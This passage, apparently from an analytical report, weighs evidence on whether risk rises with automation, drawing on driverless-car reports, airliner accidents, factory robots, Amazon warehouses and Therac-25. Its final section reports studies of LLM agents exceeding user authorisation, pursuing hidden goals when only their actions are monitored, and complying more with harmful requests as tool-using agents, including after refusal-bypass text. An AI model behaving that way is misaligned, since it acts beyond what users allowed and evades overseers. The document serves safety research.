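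**System failures** are malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably and lead a person to take over. Counting only these failures excludes precautionary takeovers, so it should show more clearly how reliable the technology is. But a company might not report a takeover in which the car misjudged a pedestrian without any malfunction, even though such a mistake could be more dangerous than a broken sensor.

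**Vehicle immobilisations** are stops in an active traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Companies must report how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stopped at once. These reports could reveal common-cause failures that don't show up in crash rates.

The definition may still leave out many disruptive stops. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. A car that waited for remote advice and then drove on might not count as immobilised. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), warned the DMV about this gap while the rules were in draft.

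**Hard braking** means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It may indicate a risk of rear-end crashes, which made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. But SFMTA notes that a car may brake hard because it responded well to a sudden hazard or failed to anticipate one. The rule also applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, which excludes nearly all of San Francisco's streets.

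Mileage may prove the most useful addition, because researchers can use it to calculate crash rates. Companies must now report it even for commercial services, so researchers no longer have to rely on figures companies choose to publish. SFMTA had asked for mileage by county and large city, because a statewide total makes it hard to compare cars that drive in different places.

Monthly reports began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, so the record is still short. In time, researchers could use it to compare a single company's crashes and hard braking per mile with and without a test driver. The comparison would have to account for differences in routes and software.

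### From takeovers to risk at each level

A disengagement count depends on both how often the car needs help and how readily people intervene. The invented figures below, per million miles, describe the same car with two different test drivers.

| | Alert driver | Trusting driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations caused by the software | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous situations in which the driver takes over in time | 95 | 70 |
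| Unnecessary takeovers | 100 | 10 |
| Total disengagements | 195 | 80 |
| Dangerous situations that nobody stops | 5 | 30 |

The car with the trusting driver has 59% fewer disengagements but six times as many dangerous situations that nobody stops. Without a driver, all 100 would go unstopped, so removing the alert driver would multiply the number of unstopped situations by 20, and removing the trusting driver would multiply it by 3.3. An analyst who knew only the total number of disengagements could not calculate either ratio and might conclude that the trusting driver's car was safer. A count of how often people interrupt a coding agent would have the same problem.

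Simulation can estimate what would have happened without the driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles, counts both actual collisions and the takeovers that would have ended in one according to Waymo's simulations. Such an estimate is much closer to the harm that a driver prevents, but it depends on the company's assumptions about how the car and other road users would have behaved. It also can't include dangers that nobody noticed and that passed without a collision.

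California's old reports could not have shown how risk changes across the SAE levels, even with perfect simulations, because they excluded Level 2 and recorded the number of takeovers but not how much harm followed.

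## Aviation accidents and cockpit automation

Aviation accident records measure harm much better than California's disengagement reports do. Manufacturers have been adding automation to jets since the 1950s, and the two largest, Airbus and Boeing, publish accident and flight counts going back more than 60 years. Because airliners still carry pilots, these records show what happens when machines do more of the flying under supervision, but not what happens when supervision ends.

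### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology. The table shows the last ten-year average that Airbus gives for each generation and its ratio to the previous generation's average.

| Generation | First in service | Cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ratio |
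|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (about 1981) | – |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (about 2008) | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.14 (2025) | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls that limit what pilots can do | 0.04 (2025) | 0.29 |

The rate falls at every step, but automation doesn't account for all of the decline. The first two ratios compare different periods as well as different aircraft, and flying became safer for many other reasons. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written by a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists more reliable engines, better flight simulators, training in teamwork, standard procedures, safer approach routes and wider sharing of safety data.

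These measures can have large effects. In 1998, a team from US industry and government set out to cut the death rate in US commercial aviation by 80% by 2007, and it reported an 83% reduction. No new generation of aircraft entered service in those years, although airlines were replacing old jets with newer ones.

Some of the new equipment also gave pilots better information without taking decisions away from them. Fatal accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground are 87% rarer in generation 3 aircraft than in generation 2. Airbus credits better navigation displays, flight management computers and terrain warnings. A terrain warning alerts pilots that they are about to hit the ground, but they still have to pull up.

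Fly-by-wire is a better example of a machine with more authority. The pilot's controls send signals to computers, which normally block commands that would stall the aircraft. Fatal accidents from loss of control in flight are 91% less common in fourth-generation aircraft than in third-generation aircraft, as one would expect if this protection works.

Generation 3 and 4 aircraft can be compared over the same years, but they still differ in age. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. These aircraft were 20, 32 and 34 years old, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), and one crashed after an engine separated from its wing. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, because its own aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

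Both manufacturers exclude the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause. Including it would raise the generation 4 average by only about 0.005.

Boeing's figures by model allow a narrower comparison, within the 737 family. These rates cover each model's whole service life.

| Model | Hull losses with deaths | Rate per million departures | Ratio |
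|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 | – |
| 737-300 to -500 | 21 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 | 3.4 |

A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair. The rate fell by about 70% at each of the first two steps, then more than tripled with the MAX. The ratio for that last step is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 16. That interval is too narrow because its calculation assumes the two MAX crashes were independent, when both involved the same design fault.

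Fatal accidents have become less frequent and, on average, less deadly. In Boeing's data, each fatal accident killed an average of 36 people on board from 2016 to 2025, compared with 48 in earlier years. Including the Air India crash raises the recent figure to 42.

### How crews of automated aircraft get into trouble

The FAA working group looked for weaknesses in how pilots use autopilots, automatic throttles and flight management computers. It reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, 734 incident reports by pilots and controllers, and data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. The table shows how often investigators had identified each problem in the 26 accidents, and one accident could involve several problems.

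| Problem | Share of accidents |
|---|---|
| Error in flying by hand | Over 60% |
| Pilots out of the control loop, so unready to take over | Over 50% |
| Pilots less aware of what the aircraft was doing | Over 50% |
| Error in selecting an automation mode | 27% |
| Too much confidence in the automation | About 25% |
| Equipment malfunction | 15% |

Mode errors arise because an autopilot has several modes, such as holding a speed, holding a rate of climb or following a stored route, and sometimes switches between them without a command from the pilot. In 2004, the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet used a mode that holds the rate of climb. The aircraft reached 41,000 feet with dangerously little speed and later crashed. Calling out each mode change didn't fully prevent confusion. Pilots did better when they worked out beforehand what the aircraft would do in their chosen mode.

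The errors in hand flying are also partly a problem of automation. They tended to occur in the same accidents as difficult handovers from the autopilot and poor understanding of the automation, and some pilots didn't notice that the automation had disconnected. Airlines and trainers told the working group they feared manual skills were fading, as Bainbridge had predicted for plant operators. Few had direct evidence, because airlines rarely collect data on these skills.

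These percentages do not measure the rate of harm. The working group chose accidents that involved the systems it was studying, and it warns that its figures do not represent all accidents. A new problem can also account for a large share of accidents while the total falls. Suppose mode errors caused 27% of fatal accidents in generation 3 jets and none in generation 2. They would then cause about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in generation 3, but the total would still have fallen from 1.11 per million in generation 2 to 0.14 in generation 3.

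### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. Summaries of the final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, give this sequence:

1. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the aircraft's computers received inconsistent readings. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a backup mode, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The aircraft had now lost its automatic protection against a stall.
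2. The copilot who was flying raised the nose too far, and the aircraft climbed. Both copilots realised that they had lost reliable speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that problem.
3. The aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, as AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.
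4. The crew did nothing to recover. Flight Safety Foundation explains that they either thought the warnings were false or took the shaking as a sign of excessive speed. The aircraft remained stalled until it hit the sea.

The poor handover from the autopilot to the pilots caused most of the harm. The loss of speed readings was temporary, and the aircraft could still fly. But neither copilot had training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. FlightGlobal reports that the BEA attributed the excessive control movements to surprise and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected.

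The A330 has three sets of speed probes, but ice affected more than one of them at about the same time, which is a common-cause failure. The pilots had a warning, but its behaviour was confusing. It stopped when the measured speed became very low and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, even though lowering the nose was the right thing to do.

The A330 belongs to the most automated generation of airliners, but the pilots were flying by hand when they lost control. Whether to blame a high level of automation therefore depends on when the analyst measures it. Because of the automation, pilots rarely flew by hand at altitude, and then this crew had to do so without warning. The stall protection would probably have prevented the stall if it had remained active.

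Airbus' latest ten-year average for fourth-generation aircraft includes no fatal loss-of-control accidents. Air France 447 crashed in 2009, before that ten-year period.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and are mounted further forward and higher. These differences changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS operated only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. In its original form, it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It could activate repeatedly without the pilots' approval.

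**Lion Air 610** crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to a stall. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times with electric switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to stop the dive.

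Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft. The crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. Their written report left out important details, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

**Ethiopian Airlines 302** crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Pilots now knew about MCAS, and Boeing had told them how to cut power to the motor. Soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa, one sensor began giving false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup hand wheel. They restored the power, probably to use the electric switches, and MCAS activated again.

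The single-sensor design was the main fault in both crashes, because one bad reading could activate MCAS. Missing information made the Lion Air fault much harder to handle. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and took the recommended first step, but after the handover they had to do a task that was physically impossible for them at that speed.

The level of automation also contributed to the crashes, since software that only advised the pilots could not have forced the nose down, but it does not explain them by itself. MCAS still acts without the pilots' approval in the redesigned MAX, and Boeing records no further MAX hull losses up to the end of 2025. MCAS now compares both sensors, but the redesign also reduced its action authority by limiting it to one activation per event and preventing it from overpowering the pilots' controls. Pilots received new training as well, so the improvement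 cannot be credited to the second sensor alone.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in fighter jets takes control from the pilot more forcefully than MCAS does, and it appears to save lives. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The pilot doesn't have to approve the manoeuvre but can override it.

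Automatic ground collision avoidance is useful because hard turns can make fighter pilots pass out. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student who lost consciousness in an F-16 during training. The aircraft was heading for the ground when the system pulled it up, and the student came round during the recovery. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

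DefenceTalk reports that before the system arrived, the US Air Force had 34 crashes of F-16s into terrain between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those deaths. If both figures are right, pilot deaths would fall by about 74%, a risk ratio of 0.26.

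That ratio is a forecast by the system's developers, not a comparison of death rates per flying hour with and without it. The saves are still good evidence that more autonomy can reduce harm, because in at least one of them the pilot was unconscious and could not have acted on a warning. The system also has a much narrower function than an autopilot. It acts only at the last moment, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who has the aircraft under control.

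### Drones that land themselves

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) compares accidents involving two US Army drones that land differently, the Hunter and the Shadow. A pilot standing beside the runway lands the Hunter by remote control, which is difficult because left and right are reversed when the aircraft flies towards the pilot. The Shadow takes off from a launcher and lands automatically, usually without help from its operator.

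| | Hunter | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | By a pilot | Automatic |
| Accidents | 32 | 24 |
| Accidents involving human factors | 15 (47%) | 5 (21%) |

Seven of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents happened during landing, and three more involved pilot error at takeoff. Without those ten accidents, human factors would have contributed to 5 of the remaining 22, or 23%, which is close to the Shadow's share. This suggests that automatic launch and landing removed one group of human errors and left the others largely unchanged.

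Automatic landing also introduced a new kind of accident, failure of the landing system, for which Williams had to add a category. We can't tell from his figures which landing method is safer, because he doesn't say how many landings either drone made. The aircraft are also very different, since the Hunter weighs about five times as much as the Shadow and has two engines.

By 2009, the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators, which pilots landed remotely. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) attributes 36% of the losses to human error and reports that 15% occurred during landing. A perfect automatic landing system would therefore have saved only about ten aircraft, unless it also prevented losses in other phases of flight.

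John Young, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, blamed the lack of automatic landing for the Air Force's drone losses being much higher than the Army's. He expected automatic landing and other changes to cut losses by 25%, but the Pentagon had no data to support the comparison with the Army, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that the Air Force has since adopted automatic takeoff and landing for the Reaper, a larger drone, but still requires a human crew.

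Automatic landing does not guarantee a low accident rate. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that accident rates rose in fiscal years 2019–2021 for both the Shadow and the Gray Eagle, another drone that lands automatically. Equipment failures caused most of the accidents, but human errors also increased significantly.

### Lower rates, new failures and unseen rescues

Risk fell with each new generation of airliners, but by a different proportion each time (the ratios between generations are 0.45, 0.13 and 0.29). Nothing in the aviation record shows the constant ratio above 1 that multiplicative growth would require. The generations are also not strictly levels of autonomy, because two pilots supervise the newest airliners just as crews supervised the oldest.

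The evidence fits a different pattern, in which average accident rates fall while new kinds of failure appear. Mode confusion and faulty automatic landings could hardly happen without automation. A shared design can also spread a new fault across a whole fleet. Every 737 MAX had MCAS, so regulators grounded the fleet worldwide after the second crash.

Accident reports are a poor way to compare the failures automation causes with those it prevents. If an automatic system prevents 90 crashes and causes 10, investigators will write 10 reports that mention it and none about the 90 it prevented. The fighter system is unusual because the Air Force counts the crashes it prevents.

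Reports leave out most rescues by pilots too. According to the FAA working group, observers recorded a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, and only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had programmed it. Pilots dealt with nearly all of these problems without an accident. The Lion Air crew who landed safely the day before the crash would have attracted little attention if the next flight had also landed safely.

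A successful rescue may count as a failure in accident statistics. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and the captain landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. Everybody survived, and the working group credits the aircraft's stall protection with helping. The flight still appears in the accident tables as a generation 4 hull loss.

Accident rates per flight avoid part of this problem because every prevented crash lowers them. But they cannot show whether the pilot, the automation or a better engine prevented a given crash.

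## Injuries and accidents in automated factories, warehouses and plants

Most people who work near industrial robots neither supervise nor control them, unlike pilots, who supervise the automation that flies their aircraft. Factory and warehouse records therefore show how automation affects people who only share a building with it. Researchers usually measure automation in these workplaces by the number of robots per worker, which reflects the amount of machinery rather than its level of autonomy. Adding a second welding robot doubles the count even if both robots repeat the same fixed movements.

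### Industrial robots and injury rates

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared injury rates across US commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. The injury data came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and covered 2005 to 2011, according to the trade publication Smart Industry.

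Firms may buy robots where the work is more dangerous, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If carmakers across the country install robots, a zone with many car workers counts as more exposed, regardless of what its own factories bought. The researchers also used robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in the same American industries, which limits the influence of local booms and slumps. The method still assumes that nothing else made injury rates change differently in zones with many car workers.

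Gihleb and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots led to about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. EHS Today's *Industrial robots can reduce injuries* (2024) gives that increase as 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers. In a 2020 version of the study, Gihleb and colleagues put the reduction at about 16%, a risk ratio of 0.84. The reduction was 28% in manufacturing, and they detected no effect in sectors with few robots. This pattern supports their interpretation that robots reduced injuries, since a general improvement in safety in the zones with more robots would probably have shown up in the other sectors too.

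Less physically demanding work may be one reason. Gihleb and colleagues followed individual workers in Germany and found that the same relative increase in robot exposure made jobs 4% less physically intense and reduced disability by 5%. But the American zones with more robots also had more drug- or alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems, which workplace injury records don't include.

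Results from other countries differ. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites a South Korean study in which robots reduced injury claims, especially for permanent disability, and a Norwegian study in which they increased sick leave. In Norway, injuries rose among technical maintenance staff, and routine manual workers had more muscle and joint problems.

Robots may also increase deaths while reducing other injuries. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 33 US states. A 10% increase in robot exposure reduced the rate of nonfatal injuries by 0.9% but raised the rate of fatal ones by 1.3%. For 1996 to 2010, this implies about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year.

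Whether risk rose or fell depends on the value placed on a death. Ang and colleagues valued the avoided injuries at $1.9 billion a year and the added deaths at $262 million to $516 million, so expected harm fell. It would have risen only if each death were valued at more than about $45 million. A safety manager would need to look at both injuries and deaths to see this tradeoff.

### Deaths during maintenance and restart

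A direct count of robot-related deaths is much lower. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Layne searched the descriptions in the federal census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each match.

The estimate of 42 additional deaths a year therefore can't consist mainly of robots striking people, unless Layne missed nearly all such cases. Ang and colleagues found a significant increase in deaths involving tools and equipment, a category that includes ladders and hand tools. Robots might have changed which jobs people do with that equipment, or the states with more robots might have differed in ways the method didn't capture. Ang and colleagues also cite an earlier study, based on OSHA inspections, that found a statistically insignificant increase in deaths, and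 their nonfatal result has more support.

Layne's count is uncertain because there is no agreed definition of a robot. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where he works, earlier counted 61 deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017).

Deaths were steady, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, and the number of robots per American manufacturing worker also rose several-fold. Deaths per robot therefore almost certainly fell. But most of the cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, so we can infer little from the trend about newer robots that move around or work beside people.

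In 32 of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the victim. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. In another, a moulding machine began its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools.

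A traditional robot works inside a cage, which protects people as long as they stay outside. People go inside to do maintenance, and their safety then depends on somebody having cut the power and locked it off. The robot is equally autonomous in both situations, but the danger is much greater inside the cage. A jammed machine can also look as though it has stopped when it is only waiting for a signal from a sensor, and clearing the jam may trigger that signal and start the machine moving again.

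Maintenance was involved in 42% of the deaths in the first half of Layne's study period and 73% in the second. Better records may explain part of that rise, because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011. Ang and colleagues cite a South Korean study that attributed only 6 of 203 maintenance deaths in manufacturing to robots.

### Amazon's robotic warehouses

Amazon offers a more direct comparison, because it runs warehouses with and without robots. In 2012 it bought Kiva, whose robots carry shelves of goods to workers. The workers stand at a station and pick items as the shelves arrive, instead of walking long distances between shelves.

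Two analyses seem to disagree about whether serious injuries are more common where robots are used. *Primed for Pain* (2021), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, used Amazon's injury reports to OSHA to compare warehouses that ship small and medium-sized items. It found that serious injuries were more common at those with robots in every year from 2017 to 2020. Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Shows Injury Rate at Amazon Warehouses is Up From 2020* (2022) gives the coalition's figures for 2021. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found fewer severe injuries with robots but many more minor ones.

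| Measure | With robots, per 100 workers | Without robots, per 100 workers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries, 2019 (union coalition) | 7.9 | 5.1 | 1.55 |
| Serious injuries, 2021 (union coalition) | 7.3 | 5.7 | 1.28 |
| Severe injuries (Burtch and colleagues) | – | – | 0.60 |
| Non-severe injuries (Burtch and colleagues) | – | – | 1.77 |

The two analyses define serious injuries differently. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that the study by Burtch and colleagues classifies an injury as severe if it causes someone to miss work. Sprains and strains that lead to lighter duties are classified as non-severe. The union coalition counts both kinds as serious.

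This difference explains only part of the disagreement. In 2019, all Amazon warehouses combined had 5.1 lost-time injuries and 2.7 light-duty injuries per 100 workers. Applying the ratios of 0.60 and 1.77 to that mix gives about the same number of serious injuries with robots as without, not 55% more. The coalition compared raw rates, so other differences between the buildings may account for some of the gap.

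By 2020, the mix of injuries had also changed, to 2.6 with lost time and 3.3 with light duty. Applying the same two ratios to these figures would make serious injuries 25% more common with robots. The coalition attributes the change partly to a new Amazon policy of offering light duty to injured workers who might otherwise have stayed at home. If robotic warehouses used this policy more, some of the apparent shift from severe to minor injuries would be due to how injuries were classified.

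Still, a real shift is plausible. Robots take over walking and heavy lifting, which removes some of the more dangerous tasks, but the remaining work is faster and more repetitive, which causes strains. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to the faster pace, and the rise was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day. Carrier Management (2020) reports that workers in traditional warehouses were expected to handle about 100 items an hour, compared with up to 400 in robotic ones.

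Because work is faster with robots, it matters whether injuries are counted per worker or per item handled. Suppose that workers have 1.55 times as many serious injuries with robots but handle four times as many items. Serious injuries per worker would rise by 55%, while serious injuries per item would fall by 61%. The first figure matters more to a worker, and the second to anyone estimating the harm from shipping a given number of parcels. The fourfold increase relies on an upper figure of 400 items for one kind of job, so the true fall per item would be smaller.

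Events in 2020 fit the idea that the pace of work affects injury rates. Amazon stopped disciplining workers for low productivity for much of that year because of the pandemic, and the gap in injury rates between warehouses with and without robots shrank to 14%. The robots were still there, but management was using them differently. Many other things changed in 2020 too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

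Amazon calls the findings on robotic warehouses flawed and outdated, according to InternetUA (2026). When journalists at Reveal reported in 2020 that injury rates were 50% higher at robotic sites, Amazon disputed the label "serious" for the injuries, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon says that in US warehousing, recordable injuries, meaning those that need more than first aid, fell by 39% in the six years to 2025, and injuries with lost time fell by 79%.

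These reductions were also uneven. Applied to the coalition's 2019 figures, they imply that lost-time injuries fell from 5.1 to about 1.1 per 100 workers, while other recordable injuries rose from 3.9 to about 4.4. The Nation (2024) reports that critics say Amazon publicises its progress on lost-time injuries but not its high rate of light-duty injuries.

The dispute over pace is harder to settle. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, concluded that Amazon's own studies had linked speed to injuries and that the company had refused to slow the work down. Amazon replied that one of those studies was flawed, and that injuries had fallen while deliveries got faster. But deliveries can speed up without anyone working faster, for instance if goods are stored closer to customers, so that trend does not show that a faster working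 pace is safe. Amazon also points to a case in Washington state in which a judge ruled, and an appeal upheld, that the regulator had not established that the pace was hazardous.

In December 2018, an automated machine in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), 24 workers went to hospital and 30 more received treatment at the scene.

### Are some accidents normal?

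The robot studies estimate how injuries change as robots become more common, and the warehouse studies compare two kinds of building. None of them grades workplaces by level of automation and reports an injury rate at each level, so they can't show whether the risk ratio from one level to the next stays constant.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the most influential theory of accidents in nuclear and chemical plants in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly coupled they are, rather than by how automated they are. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little time to stop and think. Perrow placed nuclear plants high on both scales and most manufacturing low on both.

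Perrow starts from the fact that parts fail and people make mistakes. Operators can see what has gone wrong in a simple system, but in a complex one, two or three small failures may combine in ways they don't understand, and tight coupling lets the damage spread before they work it out. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts and possible interactions.

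The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was his main example. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core melted.

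Automation could move a plant either way on Perrow's scales. A fast controller that links several processes makes them more tightly coupled. An automatic shutdown that leaves the plant in a stable state gives operators more time to respond. If Perrow is right, two plants with the same level of automation could have very different risks of a major accident.

Researchers at Berkeley objected that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. Todd LaPorte and Paula Consolini described this work in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), which draws on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply. These organisations train constantly, reward people for reporting mistakes, and have several people watch the same operation. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank. Perrow had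 thought this nearly impossible, because complex systems need people on the spot to use their judgement while tightly coupled ones need strict central control.

The reply shows that good organisation can keep accidents rare, but the researchers chose organisations already known for their safety, so they could not tell how many others had followed the same practices and still had accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming near misses in a system with an excellent public safety record, and he thought this fitted Perrow's theory better.

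Perrow's theory has a weakness too, because it gives no accident rate. A plant that runs safely for 40 years doesn't refute it, since the accident may still happen. Neither side provides figures that could confirm or rule out multiplicative growth.

### Therac-25

The accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, show how much can depend on one safeguard. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

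The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position.

On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met, as when a microwave oven won't run with its door open. The Therac-20 also had a computer, but its hardware could protect the patient without it. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the old hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis did not cover software errors.

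In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", but the operator's instructions gave no useful explanation of the code. Because minor faults were common, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose.

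The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, students who typed unusual sequences sometimes blew the machine's fuses, but nobody received an overdose, because the hardware cut the beam. The error was therefore less likely to harm a patient on the Therac-20. The earlier calculation with removable checks treated every check as equally good, but here a single hardware check made the difference between a blown fuse and a lethal dose.

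The Therac-25 was also somewhat more automated than its predecessor, so a scale of automation would rank it higher and appear to predict the accidents, even though the relevant difference was the missing interlocks. A human operator set up and started each treatment on both machines, and AECL could have given the software the same tasks while keeping the old interlocks. After the accidents, the company added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. This restored a safeguard without reducing the level of automation, since the computer still ran the machine.

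## Controlled tests of software agents

The most direct test of the claim would keep the agent and its tasks the same and change only the amount of human supervision, but researchers have rarely run it. Most studies compare only two settings, change several things at once or measure something other than harm, so they can't establish that risk grows multiplicatively. They can suggest whether a particular kind of autonomy increases bad behaviour, and by roughly how much.

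### Approval and consultation

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the cleanest experiment on approval. Researchers set a message-writing agent to require approval for every message, only for messages that seemed to contain sensitive information, or for none. They measured privacy concerns and trust rather than harm. Concern and trust may differ a lot from how often an agent leaks something.

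Yan's experiment with human supervisors suggests that removing approval of every action would multiply overreach by about 2.5.

Agents can also ask for guidance without being forced to. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent read a forum but not post there. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and rejects any proposal that goes beyond what the agent is allowed to do, but never volunteers advice. Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools).

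The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6%, about 1.5 times as high, when it did not. But the agents chose whether to consult the user, and judging by these percentages, they did so in only about a third of runs. More cautious models may ask more often and overstep less, in which case requiring the others to ask might not reduce overstepping much. An experiment that chose at random which runs required consultation would test whether consultation itself lowers the rate.

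Supervision may even backfire. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring an agent's actions but not its reasoning made several models more likely to pursue hidden goals.

### From chatbot to agent

Several studies compare a model that only answers questions with the same model working as an agent. In *AgentHarm* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 72.7% of harmful requests in chat but only 50.0% of similar requests that required it to use tools. The share it did not refuse was 1.8 times as high for the agent. The ratio was 1.6 for Claude 3 Haiku. But when the researchers added text designed to bypass refusals, Haiku refused more often as an agent than in chat. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) also reports that models were less safe on 52 common malicious prompts when they operated a computer.

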